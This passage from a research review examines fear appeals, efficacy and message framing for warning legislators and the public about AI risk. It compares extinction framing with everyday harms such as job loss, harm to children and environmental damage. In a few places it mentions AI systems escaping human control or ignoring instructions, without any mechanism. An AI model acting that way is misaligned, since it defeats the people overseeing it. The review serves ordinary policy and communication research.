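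Witte's examples show that a warning can fail to convince people they are in danger or fail to tell them what would protect them. In 1988, US health and environmental authorities advised 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed their own homes had less radon than average. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, European governments tried to reassure people who were already worried. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of accidents, while 40 percent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

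AI catastrophe looks more like the nuclear case. Witte draws on research by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that people judge hazards partly by how much they dread them and how unfamiliar they are. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored high on both, and Witte suggests that such hazards combine high perceived threat with low perceived efficacy. Human extinction from a technology that does not yet exist would presumably score at least as high, but only among people who find the danger plausible. For a legislator who doesn't, the perceived threat is low, as it is with radon.

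### Four versions of an AI briefing

The model's predictions are easiest to see in a briefing that varies threat and efficacy separately:

| Threat | Efficacy | What the briefing tells a legislator | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | People could lose control of AI within years, and everyone could die. A bill requiring independent tests has sponsors in both parties and could pass this session. | Asks to see the bill and talks to its sponsors |
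| High | Low | People could lose control of AI within years, and everyone could die. Nobody knows how to prevent this, and only a worldwide agreement would help. | Avoids the subject, decides the danger is exaggerated, or resents the briefer |
| Low | High | AI systems sometimes behave in unexpected ways. A bill requiring independent tests has sponsors in both parties and could pass this session. | Does nothing, because the problem seems minor |
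| Low | Low | AI systems sometimes behave in unexpected ways. Nobody knows how to prevent this, and only a worldwide agreement would help. | Does nothing |

An advocate who used the second version might conclude that extinction is too extreme a claim for politicians, when the problem was that the message lacked a bill. One who used the third might wrongly conclude that legislators don't care about testing, and either mistake would lead the advocate to change the wrong part of the message.

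However, the model can't predict how much threat is too much, because nobody has a common scale for comparing a legislator's fear with their confidence in a bill. After a frightening briefing, one can explain success by saying that efficacy was high enough, or failure by saying that it was too low. Only experiments that measure or vary efficacy independently can show whether the explanation is right.

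The model was also built for dangers that experts broadly agree on. People who reject a warning about smoking are probably being defensive, but those who reject a warning about AI extinction may have found the argument weak, as some AI researchers do. A better bill would not make the argument more convincing to them.

### What happens on average

The largest collection of evidence favours frightening messages. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments on 248 separate samples, with 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none at all. Averaged over attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the frightening messages did better by 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), so the average person who saw one ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61 percent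 of the comparison group.

In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, frightening messages increased it by a d of 1.00, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In road safety, the estimated effect was only 0.11 and could have been zero. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses one possible reason. Some psychologists think that emotions mainly help people learn from what they have done, rather than directly causing them to act. On this view, fear after a near miss teaches a driver not to overtake on a bend, but an advertisement gives the driver no mistake to learn from.

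Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for conditions in which fear appeals backfire on average, and found none. But results varied across studies far more than chance would produce. In a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts with 52 smokers, a frightening message was much less effective than a milder one at getting them to do what it recommended (d = -1.57), even though the frightening message included a statement about efficacy. One small sample proves little, but a positive average effect doesn't rule out a message backfiring with some audiences.

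Making an already frightening message more frightening doesn't seem to make it more persuasive. Across 21 samples comparing high with moderate fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average difference close to zero (d = -0.05). The true average could plausibly lie between -0.34 and 0.24, so a modest benefit or a modest harm remains possible. But the result suggests that advocates who already describe a serious danger have little to gain from making the description more frightening.

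Frightening messages seem to work better when they make the danger personal. Messages that stressed only severity had an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.39 for those that also stressed the audience's own susceptibility. Stressing severity alone improved attitudes and intentions but did not reliably change behaviour. An extinction warning describes an extremely severe danger, but a legislator may find it too abstract to feel personally at risk.

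A small 1965 experiment by Powell suggests the same. A message about a threat to the listener's family was persuasive (d = 0.84), while a message about a threat to the nation had no effect (0.01). A message about a threat to the listener personally seemed to backfire (-0.52), which doesn't fit the general pattern. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so none of these figures is reliable.

The overall average may also overstate how well fear appeals work on legislators, because most samples were of university students. The 145 student samples, out of 248 in total, had an average effect of 0.34. The 45 samples from the general population averaged 0.14, with a plausible range that started at zero. The two groups' ranges overlap, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, fear appeals persuade ordinary adults less than half as much as they persuade students. Only 13 samples dealt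 with environmental or social issues, the category closest to AI, and they averaged 0.24.

### Does fear work without a solution?

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok think that averages like these hide the most important condition, which is high efficacy. *Threatening communication* (2012) covers only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and six studies qualified. A more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy helped only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that nobody should use threatening messages unless pilot studies show that the campaign also raises efficacy.

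Tannenbaum and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. Fear appeals with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. They took this as evidence that efficacy statements help but aren't necessary.

People who receive a message with no efficacy statement may still feel able to protect themselves. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus, for example, probably already knows that a vaccine exists and where to get it. The average of 0.21 therefore includes many such people and is weak evidence about people who believe they are helpless. Messages with and without efficacy statements also came mostly from different studies, which differed in many other ways.

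Experiments that varied efficacy give a better comparison, and Tannenbaum and colleagues list several. In Wong and Cappella (2009), the frightening message had no effect on people in the low-efficacy condition (d = -0.01) and a large effect on those in the high-efficacy condition (0.81). Each condition had almost 280 people, which is large for this field. In Muthusamy and colleagues (2009), the effect was small both without an efficacy message (-0.20) and with one (0.08). Ordoñana and colleagues (2009) found that fear worked about equally well without an efficacy message (0.59) and with one (0.52), but they had fewer than 50 people in each comparison.

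An older experiment, Chu (1966), contradicts the idea of a critical point. It compared high with moderate fear at three levels of efficacy. The extra fear helped most when efficacy was low (d = 1.06), which is where Witte's model predicts it should do the most harm. It made little difference at medium efficacy (d = -0.18) and helped somewhat at high efficacy (d = 0.36).

There is fairly strong evidence that frightening messages are more persuasive when people feel able to act, but only weak evidence that they do harm when people don't. Both camps now expect these messages to have small effects at best on people who feel unable to act, and they mainly disagree about whether the effect can be negative.

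For AI, the critics' narrower test is probably the better guide. Most people who receive a health warning have already heard of a remedy, such as a vaccine, condoms or quitting smoking, but few legislators have heard of any remedy for losing control of AI. A briefing that doesn't supply one will usually leave them with a low sense of efficacy.

The messenger may matter too. Fukada (1975) varied both efficacy and the credibility of the source in an experiment with women. When efficacy was low, the fear appeal failed with a low-credibility source (d = -0.19) but worked with a high-credibility one (d = 0.58). When efficacy was high, the effects were 0.31 with the low-credibility source and 0.89 with the high-credibility one. Umeh (2012) also found a larger effect for the more credible source (0.25 against 0.06), but a very small study by de Hoog and colleagues (2008) found a smaller effect for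 the more credible source (0.25 against 0.41). Tannenbaum and colleagues expected frightening messages to work better from a respected public body than from a company with something to sell, but too few studies described the source for them to check.

### Gloom about the climate

Climate change is a closer analogy to AI catastrophe than smoking is, because no individual can prevent it and much of the harm lies in the future. *"Fear Won't Do It"* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) examined how people in Britain responded to images and symbols of climate change. Frightening ones attracted attention but rarely made people feel personally engaged, and could leave them feeling helpless. People engaged more with unthreatening images related to their everyday concerns. The research relied on people's accounts of their own reactions, so it can help explain how frightening images might discourage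 someone, but not how often they change what people believe or do.

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Feinberg and Willer proposed that dire messages can reduce belief because they conflict with the idea that the world is fair. Someone who believes that people generally get what they deserve can protect that comforting belief by denying a disaster that would kill innocent children. In their first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended either with catastrophe or with possible solutions. The catastrophic ending made students more sceptical about global warming, especially those who believed strongly in a just world.

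In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested the world was either just or unjust, then watched a video in which global warming threatened children. Those who had unscrambled the "just world" sentences became more sceptical of global warming.

This would be a serious problem for warnings of extinction, which describe everyone dying regardless of what they deserve. But the samples were tiny, and the two articles in the first experiment differed in efficacy as well as gloom, since only one told readers that solutions existed. Witte's model could explain that result without reference to justice.

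A far larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), found that the effect of gloomy messages depends on what researchers measure. It tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a message designed to produce negative emotions. A control group read a literary passage instead. Participants then reported their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies, and whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, with a real tree planted for each one.

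The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than any of the other ten interventions. It didn't reduce average belief or average support for policy, which is evidence against a general backfire of the type Feinberg and Willer described. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, and it reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate.

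The result for sharing is less impressive than it looks, because people were offered a practical tip to share rather than the frightening message. The tip was that giving up meat and dairy for two out of three meals a day could cut food-related emissions by 60 percent. Sharing it took a few seconds, so it was an easy way to act on the fear, while the tree-planting task took much more effort.

Tree planting may have fallen partly because the interventions that reduced it also took the longest, and people may have wanted to finish the survey. Some of the negative effects remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, so the gloomy message may also have discouraged people.

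The loss of support among doubters is more worrying for people who warn about AI. Participants in the climate study rated their belief at about 86 out of 100 on average, so most already accepted the problem. Legislators are probably much less convinced that AI could cause extinction, which makes them more like the minority whose support fell. Reactance could explain the fall, since doubters may feel manipulated by a message that tries to frighten them. But nobody asked participants what they believed before they saw the message, so the finding relies on a statistical estimate of their earlier beliefs.

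### Fear during the pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to decide how much to frighten an already anxious public. Dorison, Coles and colleagues tested a small change of wording on 15,929 people in 84 countries (*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety*, 2022). Everyone saw the same four recommendations, such as wearing a mask and staying at home. Half read that by following them "you can protect yourself and others", and the other half that by not following them "you can endanger yourself and others".

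The wording about losses made people more anxious. On a five-point scale, their average anxiety was 2.58, compared with 2.30 for the wording about gains (d = 0.25). This difference was larger than the difference in anxiety between people who reported personal exposure to the virus and people who did not. Yet it had almost no effect on anything else:

| Outcome | Effect of loss wording compared with gain wording |
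|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.28 points higher on a 5-point scale |
| Intention to follow the recommendations | 0.03 points higher on a 7-point scale |
| Support for government measures against the virus | 0.04 points higher on a 7-point scale |
| Wanting more information about COVID-19 | 1.2 percentage points lower |

Only the difference in anxiety was clearly greater than chance. Intentions had little room to rise because they already averaged 6.47 out of 7. People disagreed more about government measures, but the wording hardly changed those views either.

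Dorison and colleagues conclude that health officials should prefer the wording about gains, since it works as well and causes less distress. Their experiment shows that making a familiar danger sound slightly worse makes people more anxious but no more likely to act. It doesn't show that warnings in general are pointless, because everybody knew about the virus, both versions contained the same advice, and most people could follow it. Telling a legislator about a danger for the first time is different, because the warning supplies new information as well as fear.

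Fear of the virus itself seems to have encouraged people to take precautions. *Functional Fear Predicts Public Health Compliance in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Harper et al., 2020) surveyed 324 people about their fear of COVID-19, politics, moral views and behaviour. Only fear predicted whether people said they had begun washing their hands more and keeping their distance. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* similarly found that people who were fearful by temperament were more willing to accept restrictions.

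Neither result comes from an experiment, so cautious people may have been both more afraid and more careful. But the findings fit Witte's model, since handwashing was a simple response anyone could carry out. The findings also concern fear of something people could see happening around them, and a message about a future catastrophe may not produce the same kind of fear.

Few experiments on vaccination messages have measured behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. The only study that counted vaccinations, by Sato and Takasaki, found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. Studies that measure only attitudes or intentions may therefore overstate the effect of frightening messages.

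A frightening message can also make people fear a different danger from the one it warns about. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of children with vaccine-preventable diseases increased people's belief that vaccines cause autism. Perhaps the pictures made any threat to children's health seem more believable. Similarly, a legislator who hears that AI could soon be powerful enough to destroy humanity might conclude that the greater danger is letting China build it first.

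### What efficacy means for a legislator

Unlike a smoker, who can act on a warning by giving up cigarettes, a legislator can't make AI safe by changing a personal habit. For legislators, efficacy has two parts, whether a bill would reduce the risk and whether they could get it passed. The second depends on colleagues, party leaders, committee time and perhaps other countries. A legislator who is convinced that a bill would work could still have low efficacy because the government has promised to block it.

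In ControlAI's campaign, more than 100 British parliamentarians signed a statement that asked the government only to keep an existing promise, whereas the group's bill to prevent superintelligence had little chance of passing. Witte's model would predict this contrast if politicians respond more readily to frightening claims when they have something feasible to do. The comparison isn't a test of the model, though, because the statement and the bill differed in other ways too.

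Health research offers another reason to ask for something specific. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked about twice as well when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated (d = 0.43), as when they recommended a repeated behaviour, such as exercising (d = 0.21). If the pattern carries over to AI policy, a frightening briefing might win a vote for a bill or a signature on a letter but do less to sustain the years of attention needed to oversee AI companies. But the studies of one-off and repeated behaviours also differed in other ways, which may explain the gap instead.

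Any reassurance advocates offer about efficacy has to be believable. The larger the catastrophe in the warning, the harder it is to find a proposal that seems both adequate and achievable. If the warning is about extinction, a rule requiring companies to publish their test results may look far too weak, and a global ban on superintelligence may look impossible to achieve. Advocates might present a modest bill as a first step and explain what it would make possible later. They might instead describe a smaller danger that the bill could plausibly prevent, but that would leave out what they fear most.

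A clear explanation could itself raise efficacy among officials who feel too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, because they would feel more able to judge a proposal. This may be one advantage of meeting in person rather than emailing, because a briefer who notices that a legislator feels overwhelmed can stop describing the danger and start discussing the bill.

In politics, it is also harder to tell acting on a danger from merely relieving fear. Witte classes angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as reactance, a way of coping with fear. But when only governments can control a danger, protest may be one of the few practical ways for citizens to reduce it. Conversely, setting up a committee on AI could be a legislature's first step towards a law, or it could let members feel that they have dealt with a frightening subject while they wait for someone else to solve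 it.

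## What happens when AI risk is framed as extinction rather than everyday harm?

Advocates for action on AI can warn of human extinction, which is often what they fear most, or of everyday harms, such as job loss or chatbots that endanger children. Since 2023, several teams have tested such messages on the public. People who read about extinction tend to rate the risk as higher afterwards, and they don't seem to worry less about present harms. But when researchers ask which dangers would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, extinction ranks at or near the bottom. None of these experiments was designed to test legislators, so they can't show directly what would make a warning credible in a briefing.

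### Does extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of an AI "doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how public debate handles such risks, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. Other critics say the extinction story suits technology companies. If these critics are right, a legislator who hears about extinction might pay less attention to biased algorithms or deepfakes, and groups that work on those problems would have good reason to resist the warning.

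Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about one topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

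The existential headlines changed people's ratings by the following amounts:

| What people rated | Scale | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

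Only the rise in AI's perceived ability to cause existential harm was clear both times after correction for the large number of tests. Reading a few headlines raised this perception by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

The only sign that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms came in May, when people who had read such headlines rated the impact of those harms lower. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it didn't recur in June. However, half of the May sample was British and the whole June sample was American, so the June experiment can't rule out that the headlines distract British readers.

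People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. More surprisingly, they gave both kinds of harm similar ratings for how significant the impact would be if they happened, even though extinction would obviously be worse than a biased hiring system. Perhaps people rated any serious harm near the top of the scale, or were as insensitive to the size of an impact as the US officials Toma and Bell studied.

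In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems. The qualification is sensible, because a survey respondent can worry about both, but a committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but saying they leave open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Testing this argument would mean comparing hearings, bills or grants before and after a surge of extinction warnings.

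### Do people believe the extinction claim?

Extinction from AI was a new idea to many people in 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. More than 90 percent didn't mention AI, according to the discussion beneath the Observatory's *Paper Summary*.

According to a summary of the study, Alexia Georgiadis gave 500 American and Dutch participants a news article or video about the danger of AI, such as a CNN clip on Stephen Hawking's fears. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5 percent to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles. Participants who had become more aware of the danger widely supported government regulation of AI, but the study found no rise in support for military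 involvement in developing it.

Georgiadis also found that, on average, 40 percent of people moved AI up their list of extinction threats, or added it for the first time, after reading or watching. This is a weak measure of belief, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will have AI in mind, whether or not the video convinced them. The study also had no control group, and people who answer the same question twice within minutes can usually guess how the researcher expects their answer to change. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which did have a control group, support the direction of the change but not its size.

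The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied included a much longer case for extinction risk, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. The question was about what would happen if AI development went ahead unimpeded, so a high answer doesn't necessarily mean that someone expected a catastrophe.

The people who knew least changed their minds most. Among those with little prior knowledge of the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. This is mildly encouraging for anyone briefing legislators, most of whom are not experts on AI. But newcomers who choose to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusually willing to listen, and people who have just heard an argument for the first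 time may change their minds again when they hear a good reply.

Tone also affects how people respond to the claim. All three articles that Johanna Roniger tested raised support for a federal AI regulator above the control group's level, so mentioning catastrophe didn't turn readers against regulation, at least on average. Although readers found the frightening article less credible, it cut the share who rated the risk of extinction "extremely low" to a third of the control group's.

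Readers of the hopeful article supported a regulator slightly more, at least partly because they found the article more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. Feeling hopeful doesn't seem to explain the difference, since frightened readers also tended to favour regulation. These findings fit the idea that fear is most useful alongside a believable remedy, but they are weaker evidence than the comparison between articles, because Roniger did not randomly vary people's confidence in regulation. Someone who already wants a regulator will probably say that regulators are effective.

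Both the hopeful and the frightening article made people somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information about AI's risks and start a conversation about them. No version replaced catastrophe with job loss or harm to children, so the experiment can't show whether either topic would have done better.

### Which harms make people want to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues compared extinction with other harms directly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, which asked them to pick the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk scored lowest.

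This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at separating messages that people would otherwise all rate highly. It also guarantees that some message comes last, even if all of them are persuasive. An extinction message might lose to one about jobs and still increase support for regulation compared with no message, as Roniger's articles did. The test had no group that saw no message, so it can't measure that effect.

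The respondents also judged the messages rather than acting on them. The purpose was to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. But people are not always good judges of what will persuade them to act, as the emails offering local data to state legislators suggested.

The abstract's claim that existential risk did worst "across all demographics" overstates the paper's results. Existential risk came fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, and worst or second worst in most other groups. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly chosen message can drag down the average. This happened to mental health, where one message described AI as a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, respondents picked mental health as most and least compelling about equally often.

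Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to explain why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people:

- People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend the worldview they already have, so they may dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth. A scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself can therefore feel unrealistic, even to someone who follows the reasoning.
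- People engage most with information that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The message test measured none of these barriers. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that most people think extinction from AI is unlikely, which is a simpler explanation. The idea that people avoid thinking about death is the least convincing of their explanations, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and messages about them did better than messages about inequality or mental health.

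Trippenbach and colleagues consider a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They argue that viewers could relate to it because they knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If so, the main obstacle for warnings about AI is unfamiliarity, which should lessen as people see more AI systems do alarming things.

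Extinction also came last in a trial published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies social movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that argues for leading with everyday harms, describes the trial. Researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index of mobilisation, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

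The essay doesn't explain how Social Change Lab calculated the index, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that it scores each harm relative to the best performer. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people acted, or that extinction was about a seventh as effective as the environment. Such an index can make small differences look large. For example, if a score of 0 meant that 25 percent of a group signed the petition and a score of 100 meant that 30 percent did, a score of 14 would mean that 25.7 percent did.

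Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, suggests what the index may contain. The lab planned to compare eight groups and measure both intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. If the final trial also had eight groups, each contained about 430 people. Differences in petition signing of less than about six percentage points could then easily be due to chance, although measures of intention might pick up smaller differences.

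The harm people find most threatening may not be the one that most moves them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a protest in London, mentions new research by Social Change Lab, possibly the same trial, which found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Environmental harm may have mobilised more people because they could see a way to act on it. Residents can oppose a data centre at a planning meeting, but they have no similar way to oppose an autonomous weapon or a superintelligent system.

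Which harm ranks first also depends on which harms researchers include. Jobs came first in the American message test, but might not have if the test had included an environmental theme. Harm to relationships did rather badly in Britain while harm to children did well in the United States, even though messages about children often concern relationships with chatbots. The two tests had similar results for extinction, but they don't reliably rank the other harms.

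Both tests come from people with an interest in mobilising the public. The American test has two authors from the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for action on AI, and another from Blue State, a communications agency. Social Change Lab advises campaigners and has received money from climate funders. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the British trial's plan was registered in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results. But an organisation that knows how to write about the environment may write a better text about data centres than about superintelligence.

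Turnout at protests is weaker evidence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the roughly 300 people at PauseAI's London march in February 2026 with the 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes far less effort than marching. The march was also a poor test of the extinction frame. According to Transformer, PauseAI organised it with a new group, Pull the Plug, the speakers' topics ranged from corporate power to extinction, and the environment was among the concerns marchers raised most.

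### Catastrophes that people can picture

Extinction may be a difficult frame partly because most accounts of it are abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants read a short story about an AI risk such as a deepfake, a harmful chatbot, biased facial recognition or a chemical weapon that AI had helped to design. Some versions followed one victim, while others gave statistics about the scale of the problem.

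Every story made readers more concerned, but stories about an individual victim had a larger effect. Readers found these stories more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one about a hypothetical future event. The others came from news reports.

A chemical attack is not an everyday harm, and a large one would be a catastrophe, yet it was easier to make compelling than bias or deepfakes. In the American message test, the message about weapons of mass destruction came third of six, ahead of inequality and mental health, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Advocates may be able to talk about mass death and still hold people's interest. Describing a specific way it could happen, with a recognisable weapon and a victim, may work much better than a general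 statement that humanity could end.

Loss of control is harder to present this way because the story has to explain why a machine would harm anyone. The vividness experiment did not test such a story. Its summary suggests describing AI systems that earn money and rent more computers until there are billions of them, instead of using a well-known puzzle about asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell. One reader objected that the puzzle was meant to illustrate a technical problem rather than to alarm people, and warned that raising concern is a good aim only if people also come to understand something true. A vivid story could make a legislator worry about the wrong mechanism and support a bill that does nothing about the real one.

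The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social problems, also favours concrete examples. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing real harms to communities, especially marginalised ones, and stressing that people design and operate AI. The research behind this advice used interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026). The institute published the advice in May 2026 but tested the frames between December 2022 and August 2024, when people had much less experience of AI.

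FrameWorks wants people to see AI's harms as matters of social justice that policy can change, which is a different goal from persuading them that extinction is possible. Some of its advice is hard to reconcile with warnings about loss of control. It recommends distinguishing AI from human intelligence and emphasising human involvement, so that people feel able to influence the technology. Someone who fears that AI will pursue its own goals has to explain how people could lose that influence. They could still follow part of the advice by pointing out that people decide whether to build such systems.

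### Should extinction come first?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to mobilise people around jobs and children, hoping that public demand will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After a coroner concluded that harmful online content had contributed to the death of the British teenager Molly Russell, public concern about children's safety helped to bring about the Act, which ministers have since extended to other problems. The essay acknowledges that nobody has shown that AI laws would broaden in the same way.

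This strategy could work even if no legislator came to believe in AI catastrophe. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 British adults in December 2025, found that the public was worried about AI and wanted it controlled. Its sample included 400 voters in constituencies where the winning margin had been less than three percentage points. An MP for such a seat could support AI regulation simply because voters want it.

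However, the MP might support regulation that doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. A law that keeps children away from companion chatbots would do nothing about a system that escapes human control inside an AI company, but requiring independent testing before release could help with both problems. Raising everyday harms is therefore most useful to people worried about catastrophe when the same remedy addresses both.

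The case for avoiding talk of extinction is weaker in a private briefing. ControlAI's statement used the word "extinction", and more than 100 parliamentarians signed it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* praises that campaign and limits its own argument to building public pressure. A legislator in a briefing has time to ask questions and doesn't need to be persuaded to march, so a message that came last in a test of mobilisation could still be the right one.

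Campaigners disagree about how far to widen the message beyond extinction. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres "symptoms" of the same underlying problem, the excessive power of a few unaccountable companies. McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will leave out concerns that lack an organised constituency.

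In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, warns against trying to create popular pressure on policymakers at all. According to Transformer, Leicht sees expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation as the field's main assets, and fears that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also expects that a broad movement would end up dropping extinction, since the proposals that draw crowds, such as a halt to building data centres, may do little to prevent it. This reverses the distraction hypothesis, with everyday harms crowding out catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi tested only whether existential headlines reduced concern about immediate harms, so their main result is not evidence for or against the reverse effect.

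Spreading the extinction message without giving people something useful to do may also be dangerous. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the man police arrested had written about existential risk from AI. Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people before building a broad political movement. But it also points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. If legislators associate the warning with violence, they could become wary of peaceful advocates who repeat it, although nobody has measured this.

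People who defend stating the danger plainly often argue that the audience has a right to know. In the discussion beneath the Existential Risk Observatory's study, a member of the organisation argued that people can cope with bad news and would be angry to learn that someone had deliberately kept it from them. Plain statements also win some committed supporters. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and favours reaching people through everyday concerns, became involved after reading an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that said building a too-powerful AI would kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues would reply that people like Sherman are unusual and that the existing AI safety community is a poor guide to what persuades everyone else.

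The strongest objection to leading with lesser harms is that it can mislead people about what the speaker wants. Sherman told Transformer that extinction was the "primary concern" but that campaigners had to "take side roads" to reach it. A legislator who reads that after a briefing about children and chatbots might reasonably wonder whether the briefer cared about children at all. Outsiders already find it hard to know how far to trust the AI safety field's stated motives, according to Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. An advocate who gains a legislator's interest by talking about lesser harms could lose that legislator's trust when the real concern comes out.

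The objection doesn't apply to everyone who talks about everyday harms. Many advocates worry about both everyday harms and extinction, and starting with what a listener already understands is ordinary good teaching. This approach becomes misleading when the speaker hides the larger concern or supports a bill for undisclosed reasons. An advocate can avoid misleading listeners by opening with job loss or child safety and saying in the same meeting that extinction worries them most.

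Nobody has tested whether that order works better. The experiments gave people separate messages about different harms, or asked them to choose between such messages, so the results don't show where extinction should come in a message that covers several harms. They also took place no later than March 2026, six months before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings that alarmed many members of Congress. Extinction may sound less far-fetched now, or people may be tired of hearing about it. A new experiment could give legislators' aides the same briefing with extinction at the beginning, at the end or left out, then ask how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they trust the sender.

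## Does humour help a serious warning?

A computer scientist warning a committee that AI could kill everyone might begin with a joke: "We have built something powerful that ignores instructions and can't explain why. I have two teenagers, so I feel qualified to testify." The joke introduces the problem of controlling AI, and it could win the committee's attention and make the scientist more likeable. But it could also make the problem seem only about as serious as the ordinary difficulties of raising teenagers.

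Researchers have tested jokes and satire on subjects such as climate change and emergency planning, mostly with students and other members of the public. On average, humour makes a message slightly more persuasive. In some experiments, though, it made people less willing to act or less likely to trust the speaker. For someone who already has a legislator's attention, either effect would outweigh the benefit.

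### Why a joke can help or hurt

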